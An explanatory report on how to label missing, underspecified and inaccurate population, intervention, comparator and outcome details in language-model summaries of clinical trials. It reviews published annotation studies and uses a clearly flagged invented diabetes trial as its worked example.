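# Classifying omissions and inaccuracies in AI summaries of clinical trials by population, intervention, comparator and outcome

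## Clinical trials, their four elements and the summaries being checked

In a clinical trial, researchers test a treatment on people and record what happens to them. Many readers see only a short summary of the trial, which can now be written by large language models, programs such as GPT-4 that generate text. Medical experts who check these summaries often look for the four elements that define what a trial tested: population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). They check whether the summary includes each element and describes it completely and correctly.

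### Randomised trials and their abstracts

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants to treatments at random. One group receives the treatment being tested, and another, the control group, receives something else, such as a dummy pill, an older drug or the usual care. The researchers measure the same things in each group and compare the results.

Trials allocate treatments at random because a doctor choosing who gets a new drug might favour fitter patients without meaning to, making the drug look better than it is. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, regard protection against this bias as usually the most important advantage of random allocation. Random allocation balances the factors that affect how patients fare, including those that nobody has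 thought to measure. It also lets statisticians calculate how easily chance alone could have produced a difference between the groups, and in some trials it helps to keep patients and doctors from knowing who is taking what. These advantages depend on keeping the next allocation secret. If the person enrolling patients can guess it, the bias returns, so researchers need an unpredictable sequence and a way of hiding it. The groups may still differ somewhat at the start, particularly in small trials, but then only by chance.

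Researchers publish the trial as a journal article that opens with an abstract, usually a few hundred words long. Hopewell and colleagues list what that abstract should contain. It should state the trial's objectives and design, who was eligible, where the trial took place, the treatment intended for each group, and the primary outcome, which is the measure the researchers named in advance as the most important. It should also say how the researchers allocated participants and who was unaware of the allocation. The results should include how many people entered each group, how many were analysed, the result for each group, and the size and precision of the estimated difference. The abstract should also report important harms, a general conclusion, the registration number and the source of funding. The list updates an older extension of the CONSORT checklist, *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized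 Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, which was written because readers often judge a trial from the abstract alone.

In most work on machine-written summaries, the abstract is also the source text that experts check the summary against. *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 345 such summaries with expert ratings, uses abstracts because anyone can read them and they typically include the key results. However, Hopewell and colleagues cite several comparisons of abstracts with their full articles that found claims in the abstract that the article contradicted or did not contain, and they warn that abstracts often put a favourable slant on the findings. Checking a summary against the abstract therefore shows whether the model reported its source faithfully, but a faithful summary can still mislead if the abstract does.

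### Where the four elements come from

PICO began as advice to doctors on how to ask questions. In *The Well-built Clinical Question*, Richardson, Wilson and colleagues (1995) wanted clinicians to phrase their questions so that a search of the literature could answer them. One of their cases is a 19-year-old student with acute sinusitis, whose doctor has heard about a three-day course of antibiotics in place of the usual ten days. They wrote that a good question about her has four parts: the patient or problem, the intervention or exposure, the comparison "when relevant", and the clinical outcomes of interest. Her doctor's question is roughly whether, in adults with acute maxillary sinusitis, a 3-day course of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole cures as many people as a 10-day course, with fewer side effects and at lower cost.

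The article does not use the acronym PICO, though readers can pick out the initials. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford, where Richardson was on sabbatical that year, counts the article as the first use of PICO to formulate a question. The idea was slightly older, and Richardson and colleagues credit it to a 1993 guide to the medical literature in the journal *JAMA*.

In the 1995 article's sinusitis question, both groups take the same drug and only the number of days differs, so a reader told only that the trial was about an antibiotic for sinusitis would not learn what it compared. The article includes a comparison only "when relevant" because Richardson and colleagues had prognosis in mind as well as treatment, and a question such as how long patients survive with heart failure needs no comparison. A randomised trial always needs a comparator, because every estimate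 of the treatment's effect is a difference between groups.

Systematic reviewers, who collect and assess all the trials that bear on one question, use the same four elements to decide which trials to include. *Not so weak PICO* (Dhrangadhariya and Müller, 2023) gives the example of whether aerobic exercise (intervention) improves fatigue (outcome) in cancer patients (population) compared to usual care (comparator). A trial is relevant only if it matches all four elements. Sorting thousands of publications this way often takes two medical experts two to eight months for a single review, so people have tried to automate it. Some reviewers add a letter to PICO for study design, context or timeframe. *Not so weak PICO* also reports that experts disagree about exactly which words in an abstract make up an element, so an element's boundaries can be unclear even before anyone uses it to grade a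 summary.

If population, intervention, comparator and outcome decide whether a trial answers a doctor's question, then a summary that lacks one of them leaves the doctor unable to tell. That is the reasoning behind using PICO as a checklist for summaries. The definitions that Joseph and colleagues gave their annotators are short:

- **Population:** the types of patients in the trial, such as diabetic men or healthy adults.
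- **Intervention:** the treatment under test, for instance aspirin.
- **Comparator:** the alternative against which the researchers compare it, often a placebo.
- **Outcome:** what the researchers measured, such as mortality or the duration of a headache.

How much detail each element needs is a harder question, and the answer depends on the trial.

### An invented trial

The following trial and the drug it tests, Drug A, are invented. This report uses the trial as a running example because borderline cases are easier to judge when every fact about the trial is known.

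| Element | The invented trial of drug A |
|---|---|
| Population | 312 adults aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease |
| Intervention | Drug A, 10 mg daily for 26 weeks |
| Comparator | Placebo for 26 weeks |
| Primary outcome | Change in HbA1c at week 26 |
| Secondary outcome | Severe hypoglycaemia |
| Results | HbA1c fell 0.6 percentage points more on drug A than on placebo; severe hypoglycaemia did not differ significantly between the groups |

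HbA1c is the share of a person's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it, and it reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. It is a percentage, so a fall from 8.0% to 7.4% is a fall of 0.6 percentage points, not 0.6 per cent. Stage 3 kidney disease is a moderate loss of kidney function, which matters to prescribers because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body. Severe hypoglycaemia is blood sugar so low that the person needs someone else's help, and it is a known risk of some diabetes treatments. In the 1995 format, the question is: in adults aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease, does 10 mg of drug A a day lower HbA1c more than placebo over 26 weeks, and does it cause more severe hypoglycaemia?

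### Outcome and result

In PICO, a trial's "outcome" is what the researchers set out to measure, whereas in ordinary speech it is how the trial turned out. Annotators have to distinguish the two meanings. Joseph and colleagues told theirs that if a study finds that a drug shortens headaches, the outcome is just the duration of headache, and the shortening is the result.

In their reporting guidance, Hopewell and colleagues make the same distinction between outcomes and results in more detail. In their definition, a fully specified outcome has five parts, all of which researchers can write down before the first patient enrols. In the trial of drug A, the general domain is blood sugar control, the specific measurement is HbA1c, the figure taken from each participant is the change since the start, the figure for each group is the mean of those changes, and the time point is week 26. The result,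 available only once the data are in, consists of the figure for each group, the difference between them, and a measure of precision such as a 95% confidence interval (a range of values for the true difference that are compatible with the data).

The meaning of the second result in the table depends on its precision. "Did not differ significantly" means that the data could not rule out chance as the explanation for whatever difference there was. Hopewell and colleagues point out that the confidence interval around such a finding often includes differences large enough to matter to patients. A trial of 312 people may record very few episodes of severe hypoglycaemia in either group, and a writer who turns the finding into "drug A does not cause hypoglycaemia" claims much more than it supports.

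A summary can include a result but omit the outcome, or the reverse. For example, "Drug A worked better than placebo" leaves out what the researchers measured, while "The researchers looked at blood sugar after 26 weeks" leaves out what they found. Joseph and colleagues therefore rated results separately from the four elements. They rated each finding individually because most trials report several results, and a summary may get one right and another wrong.

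### Three tasks and what each is checked against

Researchers have asked language models for three kinds of summary. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, tried all three on a late version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but the study's design still shows clearly how the tasks differ.

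A technical summary condenses the report of one trial for readers with medical training. Shaib and colleagues chose 100 trial reports published after the model's release, so the reports could not have been in its training data, and hired three people with medical training, each of whom annotated all 100. Using only the source as the standard, the annotators looked for omissions and errors in the main result and in the population, intervention and outcome, and marked any wording that contradicted the source or introduced something new. Shaib and colleagues did not assess the comparator as a separate element, but Joseph and colleagues did a year later.

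A plain-language summary covers the same single trial for readers without such training. The source is again the standard, but the summary should leave out some of its detail and add explanations that abstracts don't contain. Shaib and colleagues accept that a few of the omissions they counted in the simplified versions were to be expected, since lay readers don't need everything a specialist does. As for additions, one summary in the *FACTPICO* collection has "wisdom teeth" where the abstract has "third molars", and another explains whiplash as an injury from the head jerking hard. An annotator who marked down everything absent from the source would penalise both. Joseph and colleagues therefore had their annotators, two fifth-year medical students, highlight each addition and judge separately whether it was true, which required medical knowledge from outside the abstract.

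The third task is synthesis, which means drawing one conclusion from many trials of the same question. Shaib and colleagues used three new annotators and 50 reviews from the Cochrane Library, a large collection of systematic reviews. Each review came with the abstracts of its trials and a conclusion by experts, which served as the reference summary. The annotators judged whether the abstracts supported the model's synthesis and whether the synthesis agreed with the experts' conclusion.

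The inputs supported most of the syntheses, yet fewer than half agreed with the experts. This can happen when a model relies on some of the trials and neglects the others, so that each sentence has a basis in the inputs but the conclusion doesn't reflect the evidence as a whole. Most of the machine-written syntheses reported a benefit from the treatment, and Shaib and colleagues suggest that the human authors may have been more cautious. The check against the inputs could also miss errors. About 41% of the reviews were too long for the model, so the researchers had it summarise each abstract and then combine the summaries. The annotators compared these syntheses with the summaries rather than the original abstracts, so they could miss errors made in the first step.

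Shaib and colleagues classified faults by PICO element in the two single-trial tasks. For synthesis, they examined agreement with the experts and the direction and strength of the claimed effect. The PICO categories are therefore most developed for summaries of a single trial, which can be checked against one abstract.

### Why one score is not enough

The simplest way to grade a summary is to mark it factual or not factual. Suppose one model summarizes the invented trial as "Drug A lowered blood sugar in older adults with diabetes," which contains nothing false. Another model writes that in adults aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease, 10 mg of drug A daily lowered HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points more than metformin, a standard diabetes drug. The comparator should be placebo, but everything else is right. A grader using only these two labels would probably pass the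 first summary and fail the second.

Neither verdict helps a clinician much. A reader of the first summary can't tell that every participant had damaged kidneys, or that drug A had outperformed only a placebo. The second contains most of what a prescriber would want to know, but also one error that could lead someone to take a patient off metformin. Clinicians need to know which element is at fault, and whether it is missing, underspecified or inaccurate, so that they know what to look up.

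Leaving out one element can obscure what a trial found, as a case from Joseph and colleagues shows. In the original trial, some participants received general advice on healthy eating and others received advice personalised to various degrees. One version of the personalised advice included a test for a gene relevant to heart health and to the need for the vitamin folate. GPT-4's summary described people who learned whether they carried the gene, and reported that carriers ate no more folate than non-carriers. It omitted the general-advice group, so a reader cannot work out what the trial found about whether personalised advice changes what people eat.

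Averages hide the same kind of thing across a set of summaries. On the four-point scale that Joseph and colleagues used, where 4 is best, GPT-4's summaries averaged 3.56 for outcomes and 3.52 for interventions, but 3.20 for comparators and 3.12 for populations. Its overall average of 3.33 doesn't show that it was weaker on comparators and populations. Alpaca, a small open model of the time, had the highest overall average, 3.53, largely because it deleted parts of the abstract and kept the rest nearly unchanged. Its summaries were no easier to read than the originals, so anyone who used that average to choose a model to write for patients would have picked one that hardly simplified the text.

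## Missing, underspecified and inaccurate elements

Annotators who report which element of a trial is at fault, and how, need labels with fixed meanings. The usual labels sound self-explanatory, yet careful people can look at the same phrase and disagree about whether it is vague or wrong. In exact terms, an element is:

- **missing** if the summary does not mention it at all;
- **underspecified** if the summary mentions it and contains nothing false about it, but leaves out a detail that the source gives and the reader needs;
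- **inaccurate** if the summary contains a statement about it that the source contradicts or does not support;
- **correct** if none of these applies.

Missing and underspecified elements are both omissions. An inaccurate element may lack details too, which causes trouble on some annotation forms.

### Why only one of the labels depends on the reader

*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025), which classifies errors in simplified texts, treats a text as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Likewise, for one element of one trial, let S be the facts about it in the source, M the facts about it in the summary, and R the details the intended reader needs. The element is missing if M is empty. It is inaccurate if S contradicts or does not support some fact in M. It is underspecified if M is not empty and S supports all of it, but some detail in both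 R and S does not follow from M.

R appears only in the definition of underspecified. Two annotators can decide whether an element is inaccurate by comparing the summary with the source, but to decide whether it is underspecified, they must first agree on which details are required, and those depend on the reader. A required detail counts only if it is also in S. If an abstract never gives the dose, a summary without the dose is not underspecified, even if a prescriber would want to know it.

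Whether a summary is underspecified depends on its reader. *PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) contains GPT-4 summaries of 500 biomedical abstracts, written for four kinds of reader, from laypeople to medical experts, and corrected by two physicians. One abstract describes 11 children with bacterial infections whose first blood test showed less than 1.0 mg/dL of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The expert version keeps that threshold and the children's median age of 16 months. The lay version omits both and gives only an age range and a remark that the levels were surprisingly low. An expert would find the lay version underspecified, but it is probably complete for a parent. If it had given the threshold as 5.0 mg/dL, it would have been inaccurate for both readers.

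Even when the intended reader is specified, annotators must judge which details matter. Joseph and colleagues quote an annotator's note on a summary of a trial that compared morphine with triamcinolone, a steroid. Both groups also received bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic, which the summary left out. The annotator still rated the intervention as accurate because the missing drug "doesn't seem very important". An annotator whose checklist required every drug in the injection would have called the intervention underspecified, even if both had understood the summary correctly.

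### An order for the questions

None of the published schemes specifies the order in which an annotator should consider the labels. The order below is reconstructed from the schemes' definitions and answer options.

1. Does the element apply to this study? If not, the label is "not applicable".
2. Does the summary mention it anywhere? If not, it is missing.
3. Does the source contradict, or fail to support, anything in the summary about it? If so, it is inaccurate.
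4. Does the summary lack a required detail that the source gives? If so, the element is underspecified. If not, it is correct.

Question 1 is there because collections of trial abstracts include some that don't belong. Joseph and colleagues gave their annotators a "not applicable" option for abstracts that described an observational study or a trial not yet run. Without that option, an annotator might record a missing comparator for a study that never had one.

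To answer question 2, the annotator has to read the whole summary, because writers who simplify a text often reorder its content. The comparator may appear only in the last sentence.

Question 3 comes before question 4 because an underspecified element, by definition, contains nothing false. An annotator who looked for absent details first could mark a vague phrase as underspecified and stop there, without recording that it was also false.

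Judged by these questions, the earlier summary "Drug A lowered blood sugar in older adults with diabetes" is missing a comparator. Its population is underspecified for a prescriber, and so is its intervention if the dose is on the list. "Blood sugar" is probably specific enough as an outcome for a patient, but a specialist would want HbA1c at 26 weeks.

### GPT-3 on 100 trials

Shaib and colleagues used labels of this kind in 2023. GPT-3 wrote a technical summary and a plain-language summary of each of their 100 trial abstracts. The technical prompt was "Summarize the above", while the plain-language prompt framed the task as rephrasing the text for a fifth grader (about ten years old). Three annotators judged the technical summary first and then the plain one.

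For the population, the intervention and the outcome, they had six answers to choose from:

- the summary does not mention the element;
- it describes the element completely inaccurately;
- it describes the element somewhat inaccurately;
- it describes the element accurately;
- the element is underspecified;
- the element is not applicable.

This list has two degrees of inaccuracy but only one of underspecification, so a summary that leaves out the disease gets the same label as one that leaves out the number of participants. To capture some of the difference, annotators who chose "underspecified" also picked a reason from another list. They then answered general questions, such as whether the summary conveyed the key results and whether it contained no errors, a minor error or a major one.

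The annotators rated most of the technical summaries as coherent, useful and faithful to the key results. They rated the plain summaries nearly as highly and also found them easy to read. Most of the faults they marked were minor. In both kinds of summary, omissions were more common than errors, and GPT-3 underspecified elements more often than it described them inaccurately.

Shaib and colleagues suggest that copying is one cause. In over 70% of the summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences closely matched sentences in the input. A copied sentence seldom misstates its source, but the model can still leave out the sentence next to it.

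In one published example, the abstract compares two targets for systolic blood pressure, 120 and 140 mm Hg, in 1,206 people with coronary artery disease and 8,127 people without it. GPT-3's technical summary refers to "intensive BP treatment" and gives neither target, while its plain summary gives both. Neither summary gives the number of participants.

That last omission turns out to dominate the results. These are the reasons that annotators gave for choosing "underspecified", with the number of articles for each:

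| Element | Technical summaries | Plain-language summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Sample size omitted: 41; other: 1 | Missing completely: 1; key details missing: 2; other: 1 |
| Intervention | Comparator not described: 2; dose or other detail of administration omitted: 1 | Missing completely: 1; comparator missing: 2; other: 2 |
| Outcome | One or more of several outcomes omitted: 8; specific measurements omitted: 4 | Some outcomes missing: 3; details important to a lay reader missing: 1 |
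| Total | 57 | 13 |

Omitted sample size accounts for 41 of the 57 reasons (72%) that annotators chose for the technical summaries. Sample size doesn't describe who the patients were, though a list of required details can reasonably include it, because it affects how much confidence a result warrants and the CONSORT guidance on abstracts includes it. Annotators could also choose "omits demographic information", but they never did so for a technical summary.

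Most of the listed reasons were a missing sample size. Without those, 16 reasons remain across 100 trials and three elements, and underspecification's lead over inaccuracy would be much smaller or might disappear. The headline result fairly reflects what the annotators marked, but it is weak evidence on whether GPT-3 tended to describe patients, drugs and measurements vaguely.

The totals of 57 for technical summaries and 13 for plain summaries are not comparable either. The list of reasons for plain summaries had no entry for sample size, and without that entry the technical total is 16. The plain list also included "missing completely" and "inaccurate" as reasons for calling an element underspecified, although these are separate labels under the definitions above. Annotators never chose "inaccurate" as a reason, but they chose "missing completely" twice, so at most 11 of the 13 cases meet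 the definition of underspecified.

The paper's main text and appendix seem inconsistent about the plain summaries. According to the main text, these had fewer omissions than the technical summaries and slightly more errors. According to the appendix, they had fewer errors and apparently more omissions outside the details on the lists. The disagreement about errors may only be about vocabulary, since "type of error" is the appendix's heading for reasons for underspecification, nearly all of which are omissions. The disagreement about omissions is harder to explain. Annotators were asked about omissions *unrelated* to the three elements, but the question is described in the appendix as being about omissions *from* them, and it is not clear which the annotators had in mind. The counts for particular reasons are safer to rely on than either general comparison.

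A more recent evaluation, *Faithful by Design* (2026), found a different main weakness in summaries that three models wrote from trial records for three audiences. Of the six dimensions it scored, unsupported claims had the worst mean score (1.55), followed by factual accuracy (2.29). All three models regularly made claims with no basis in the trial record, whichever audience they wrote for.

These scores can't be compared directly with the GPT-3 figures, because they are averages for whole summaries, while Shaib and colleagues counted faults element by element. Summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims, which is consistent with plain language needing more paraphrase and inference. It would be unsafe to assume from the 2023 study alone that omission is the main problem for these models.

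### Borderline wordings

We can use the invented trial of 312 adults aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease to test the definitions on wordings that annotators are likely to disagree about.

Some summaries describe the population only as "patients". The word fits almost any trial, so one could argue that these summaries have not mentioned the population. Shaib and colleagues treated such cases as underspecified, and their list for plain summaries gives "patients vs patients with depression" as its example of missing key details. That rule is workable but has an odd result. In "Drug A lowered HbA1c more than placebo", the population is missing, and adding "in patients" makes it underspecified, even though those words tell the reader almost nothing.

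*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example of a missing population detail. The source described two trials with 1,300 patients who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The model's version gave the number of patients but omitted the disease. This description would still pass a checklist that required only the sample size.

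**Drug class in place of a drug.** Suppose a trial tests drug A, which belongs to a class called B inhibitors. "A B inhibitor lowered HbA1c more than placebo" is true but underspecified for anyone who needs to know which drug to prescribe. "B inhibitors lower HbA1c" is broader than the trial supports, because it covers the whole class and the trial tested only one member. Some substitutes look like class names but aren't. Salvi and colleagues list "painkillers" as an incorrect synonym for anti-inflammatory drugs. The two groups overlap, but many painkillers don't reduce inflammation.

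A summary that describes a narrower group than the trial studied is inaccurate, because it adds a claim that the source doesn't support. For example, a summary might describe the participants as women aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease when nothing in the source supports "women". "Adults with diabetes" is broader than the trial's population but true of every participant, so it is only underspecified. A broader description can still be inaccurate if it misstates who took part, as "adults of all ages with diabetes" does by including ages the trial didn't study.

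If a trial enrolled 312 people, a summary that says "about 300 people" is accurate and specific enough for most readers. A systematic reviewer who wants to combine the trial with others needs the exact number and would call the population underspecified. Without "about", "300 people" is strictly false. Most annotators would presumably accept it as rounding, but one who takes the definition of "inaccurate" literally would not, so the instructions should specify how to label it.

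A single element can be both underspecified and inaccurate. The summary "Drug A lowered HbA1c in people in their fifties with diabetes" gives the wrong age and omits the participants' kidney disease. Under the order of questions above, the population is labelled only "inaccurate", so the omission is not recorded. Someone who then corrected the age would not know that the population was still underspecified.

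No single label avoids this problem. The second-lowest point on Joseph and colleagues' scale covers severe inaccuracies "and/or" missing critical descriptors, so it includes such cases, but a later reader can't tell what was wrong. Raters can avoid this by answering questions 3 and 4 separately for every element the summary mentions and recording both answers. Whether the extra label is worth having depends on how people will use the results.

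### Statements about patients in general

"Drug A helps patients" is harder to label than any of these. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, meaning a present-tense generalisation about a whole category without a word like "all", "most" or "some" to show how many members it covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give the example "children like sweets", which may refer to some, most or all children. If "patients" means "some patients", the sentence about drug A is easy to defend, since HbA1c did fall further on the drug. But a 40-year-old with diabetes and healthy kidneys will probably think it applies to them, and the trial included nobody like them.

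Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." They rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Laypeople rated the generic conclusions as broader in scope and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions and gave higher ratings than the laypeople on both measures.

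Medical experts who check plain-language summaries may miss overly broad claims. An expert may read "helps patients" as meaning only the patients in the trial, and approve a sentence that the intended reader takes as a promise of benefit. The model that wrote the sentence is no better at judging how broad the claim is.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured the problem without deciding what a generic means, by comparing the form of the conclusion in the source with its form in the summary. They counted a conclusion as restricted if it had a quantifier, was in the past tense and only described what happened, and as generalised if it was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action. They classed a summary as an overgeneralisation if its conclusion was generalised and the source's was not.

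They applied this test to 4,900 summaries by ten models, the newest from early 2025. Across all models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The models differed widely, and the Claude models stayed closest to their sources. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. That number rose to 80 when ChatGPT-4o was prompted to avoid inaccuracies. The most frequent kind of broadening was changing a quantified statement to a generic one.

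The human-written summaries used for comparison came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes experts' summaries of medical articles. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles, so shortening a paper does not alone explain the pattern.

The test is strict because it flags any move into the present tense, even though Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are warranted and useful to readers. They measured departure from the source, which is the relevant standard for a summary.

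Annotators can use tense to help classify how a summary describes the population. "Drug A lowered HbA1c in patients" reports what happened in the trial but describes the participants too loosely, so the population is underspecified. "Drug A helps patients" extends the finding to people the trial did not include. It is inaccurate if annotators read it as a general claim, which the source does not support, but underspecified if they read it as a claim about some patients. A project has to choose one reading and include it in the instructions, preferably the reading the intended audience would give. For generic statements like this, the earlier claim that inaccuracy depends only on the source and the summary is true only once annotators agree on what the summary means.

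### Two related classifications

Researchers who study text simplification, the rewriting of difficult texts in easier language, have classified the same faults differently. Devaraj and colleagues classified them by what happened to the information in a sentence. An insertion adds something the original does not mention, a deletion leaves something out, and a substitution alters something in a way that changes the meaning. The team compared insertions to failures of precision (the share of the new text's content that comes from the original) and deletions to failures of recall (the share of the original's content that survives).

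Each sentence pair received a separate label for each kind of change, because one sentence can contain all of them. The label was 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a change that preserved the main idea and 2 for a change that did not. Gibberish had its own label. A description of the population that is both vague and wrong therefore gets one label for the deletion and another for the substitution.

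Most of the sentence pairs came from encyclopaedia articles and news. In one set, professional editors had rewritten news stories for the lowest of several reading levels. About 84% of those pairs had a nontrivial deletion and under 5% had a nontrivial substitution, so human editors, too, omit far more than they misstate. But the deletion figure is probably too high, because the editors reworked whole articles and a detail cut from one sentence could reappear in the next.

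The researchers also tried the scheme on ten medical paragraphs simplified by a model trained on Cochrane reviews. All ten had nontrivial deletions, five had insertions and two had substitutions. In three of the ten, at least one change destroyed the main idea. Ten paragraphs and one annotator, a linguistics student, are too few to estimate how often these errors occur.

Devaraj and colleagues' categories record how a text changed, whereas the PICO labels record the resulting state of each element, so the same error can be classified differently. One of their examples is a licence that lets users add passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence drops that phrase, and so appears to permit the same additions to the unmodified version, which the original implicitly forbids. Devaraj and colleagues count this as a deletion. By the PICO definitions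 it would be an inaccuracy, because what remains is false. Similarly, shortening "no participants under 65" to "participants under 65" deletes only one word but makes the population wrong.

In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) studied only information loss, using only trial abstracts. GPT-4 simplified 104 abstracts, and annotators trained in linguistics wrote a question and answer for each piece of information that a reader could no longer learn from the simplified version. To decide what was worth a question, they imagined a patient who might benefit from understanding the trial. They classified each loss as a deletion, if the information was gone, or an oversimplification, if some of it remained but was too vague. Of the 1,000 losses they recorded, 74.1% were oversimplifications and 25.9% were deletions.

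The split resembles the one between underspecified and missing elements, but a deletion in *InfoLossQA* is the loss of any piece of information, not of a whole element. In one example from the instructions, the original describes 20-minute sessions of arm exercise at a stated intensity, and the simplified text mentions only the exercise. The lost duration and intensity count as deletions, but in PICO terms the intervention is still present and is underspecified. When Trienes and colleagues sorted 120 of the questions by topic, they rarely found that all the information about a main topic of the trial was missing. More than half of the questions were about details of method. The share of wholly missing elements must therefore be well below 25.9%.

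Annotators were also told to ignore factual errors, so we can't tell from the collection whether vagueness was more common than inaccuracy. This instruction also led them to class some doubtful cases as vague. For example, one trial found that an exercise with electrical stimulation improved the function of an artery in the arm, and GPT-4 shortened this to "improve arm function". The annotators recorded this as an oversimplification, but most people would take "arm function" to mean strength or movement. The source doesn't support that claim, so on that reading the outcome is inaccurate.

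Applied to the trial of drug A, the definitions give these labels:

| Change in the summary | PICO label | Devaraj and colleagues | Trienes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of placebo | Missing | Deletion | Deletion, though arguable |
| "Patients" for the full population | Underspecified | Deletion | Oversimplification |
| "Women" for "adults" | Inaccurate | Insertion | Ignored |
| "Metformin" for "placebo" | Inaccurate | Substitution | Ignored |
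| "People in their fifties with diabetes" | Inaccurate, and lacking a detail | Substitution and deletion | Oversimplification, for the kidney disease only |

The entry for placebo is arguable because, as a rule of thumb, the *InfoLossQA* instructions treat a loss as probably an oversimplification if the annotator can attach the lost information to something in the simplified text. An annotator can easily attach "than placebo" to "drug A lowered HbA1c more", and could attach almost any other detail to something with a little effort.

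The annotators seem to have applied the rule differently. One classed 9.9% of losses as deletions, another 28.2% and another 31.3%. Their sets of abstracts only partly overlapped, so differences between the texts may explain part of the gap. PICO annotators have an easier decision, since they only judge whether the summary mentions the comparator at all, not whether it still includes something that each lost detail could describe.

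## What a summary must say about each element

Annotators need a list of the details a summary should give before they can call an element underspecified. The list is fairly easy to write for a drug tested against placebo, but harder when both groups take the same drug or when the abstract never identifies the main outcome. The published schemes differ considerably in how they treat the comparator.

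### Two lists of required details

For each element, Joseph and colleagues list the critical descriptors, which they define as details "absolutely crucial to understanding the study". The CONSORT checklist for abstracts, reprinted in *CONSORT recommendations in abstracts of randomised, controlled trials on migraine and headache*, covers the same elements for researchers writing abstracts.

| Element | Critical descriptors (Joseph and colleagues) | CONSORT items for abstracts |
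|---|---|---|
| Population | Demographics; the specific condition | Eligibility criteria; setting |
| Intervention | Mentioned as an intervention; distinguishable from the comparator | Interventions intended for each group |
| Comparator | Mentioned as the alternative to the intervention; distinguishable from it | Same item as the intervention |
| Outcome | Primary outcomes | Clearly defined primary outcome |

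Neither list includes dose or duration. Under the critical descriptors, a summary describes the treatments well enough if readers can tell them apart. One word is enough when the comparator is placebo, but much more is needed when the groups receive different doses of the same drug.

### How three models scored

Joseph and colleagues took their 115 abstracts from Evidence Inference 2.0, an older collection in which annotators had marked each trial's results. They excluded abstracts that already had a human-written plain-language summary in PubMed, the main database of medical abstracts, because the models might have seen it in training. GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat and Alpaca each summarised every abstract. The two medical students then rated each element on a four-point scale:

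- **4:** mentioned and accurate;
- **3:** mentioned, but vague or somewhat inaccurate;
- **2:** mentioned, but severely inaccurate, lacking critical descriptors, or both;
- **1:** missing.

The table gives the mean ratings and three measures of the text. The findings row covers the trials' results and counts towards the overall average. Tokens are words or parts of words, and the original abstracts averaged 343.5 of them. Reading grade estimates the years of schooling needed to read a text, so a positive value for the fall in grade means easier text. ROUGE-L measures how much of the abstract's wording remains in the summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

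| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.30 | 3.12 | 2.71 |
| Intervention | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Comparator | 3.42 | 3.20 | 2.70 |
| Outcome | 3.77 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Findings | 3.46 | 3.25 | 2.80 |
| Overall average | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Length in tokens | 171 | 163 | 116 |
| Fall in reading grade | −0.61 | 2.87 | 2.92 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.479 | 0.146 | 0.136 |

All three models described interventions and outcomes better than populations and comparators. This is probably because it is hard to write a sentence about a trial without naming what the researchers tested and what it affected, but a writer can easily omit the patients or the placebo.

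Alpaca leads on every element largely because it copies sentences from the abstract. A copied sentence keeps the original age range, diagnosis and dose, while a model that rephrases must find plainer words for each and may choose the wrong ones or drop the detail.

Joseph and colleagues also prompted the models differently, asking GPT-4 and Llama-2 to explain the abstract to a fifth grader and Alpaca to make it easier for non-native speakers of English. A summary for a fifth grader should leave out more, so some of Alpaca's lead may come from its instructions. Llama-2 may also have omitted some details because its summaries were the shortest, but length can't explain much of the gap between Alpaca and GPT-4.

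### Population

A summary should name the participants' condition and the demographic facts that limit who the result applies to, usually age and sometimes sex. The severity of the condition can matter as much as its name.

The typical fault in describing the population is to write only "people" or "patients". In one abstract that Joseph and colleagues reproduce, 84 patients had stones of 5 to 10 mm in the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. GPT-4 described them as "two groups of people who all had this treatment", and the annotator noted that the diagnosis was missing. In another, all 74 patients were in class I or II of the scale that anaesthetists use to grade fitness for surgery. GPT-4 wrote only that researchers "divided patients into two groups". The annotator counted the class as a critical descriptor because it means the patients were fairly healthy and the doctors expected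 few complications. A lay summary could describe the patients as "fairly healthy" without mentioning the scale.

Annotators also have to decide how much a reader can infer. In one example from Joseph and colleagues, a trial gave 301 smokers a nicotine vaccine or placebo. GPT-4's summary said the vaccine helped "people" to quit smoking, and the annotator lowered the rating for population because the summary never called them smokers. That seems too strict, since only smokers can quit smoking. Under the earlier definition of underspecification, a detail is absent only if it does not follow from the rest of the summary, and this one does follow.

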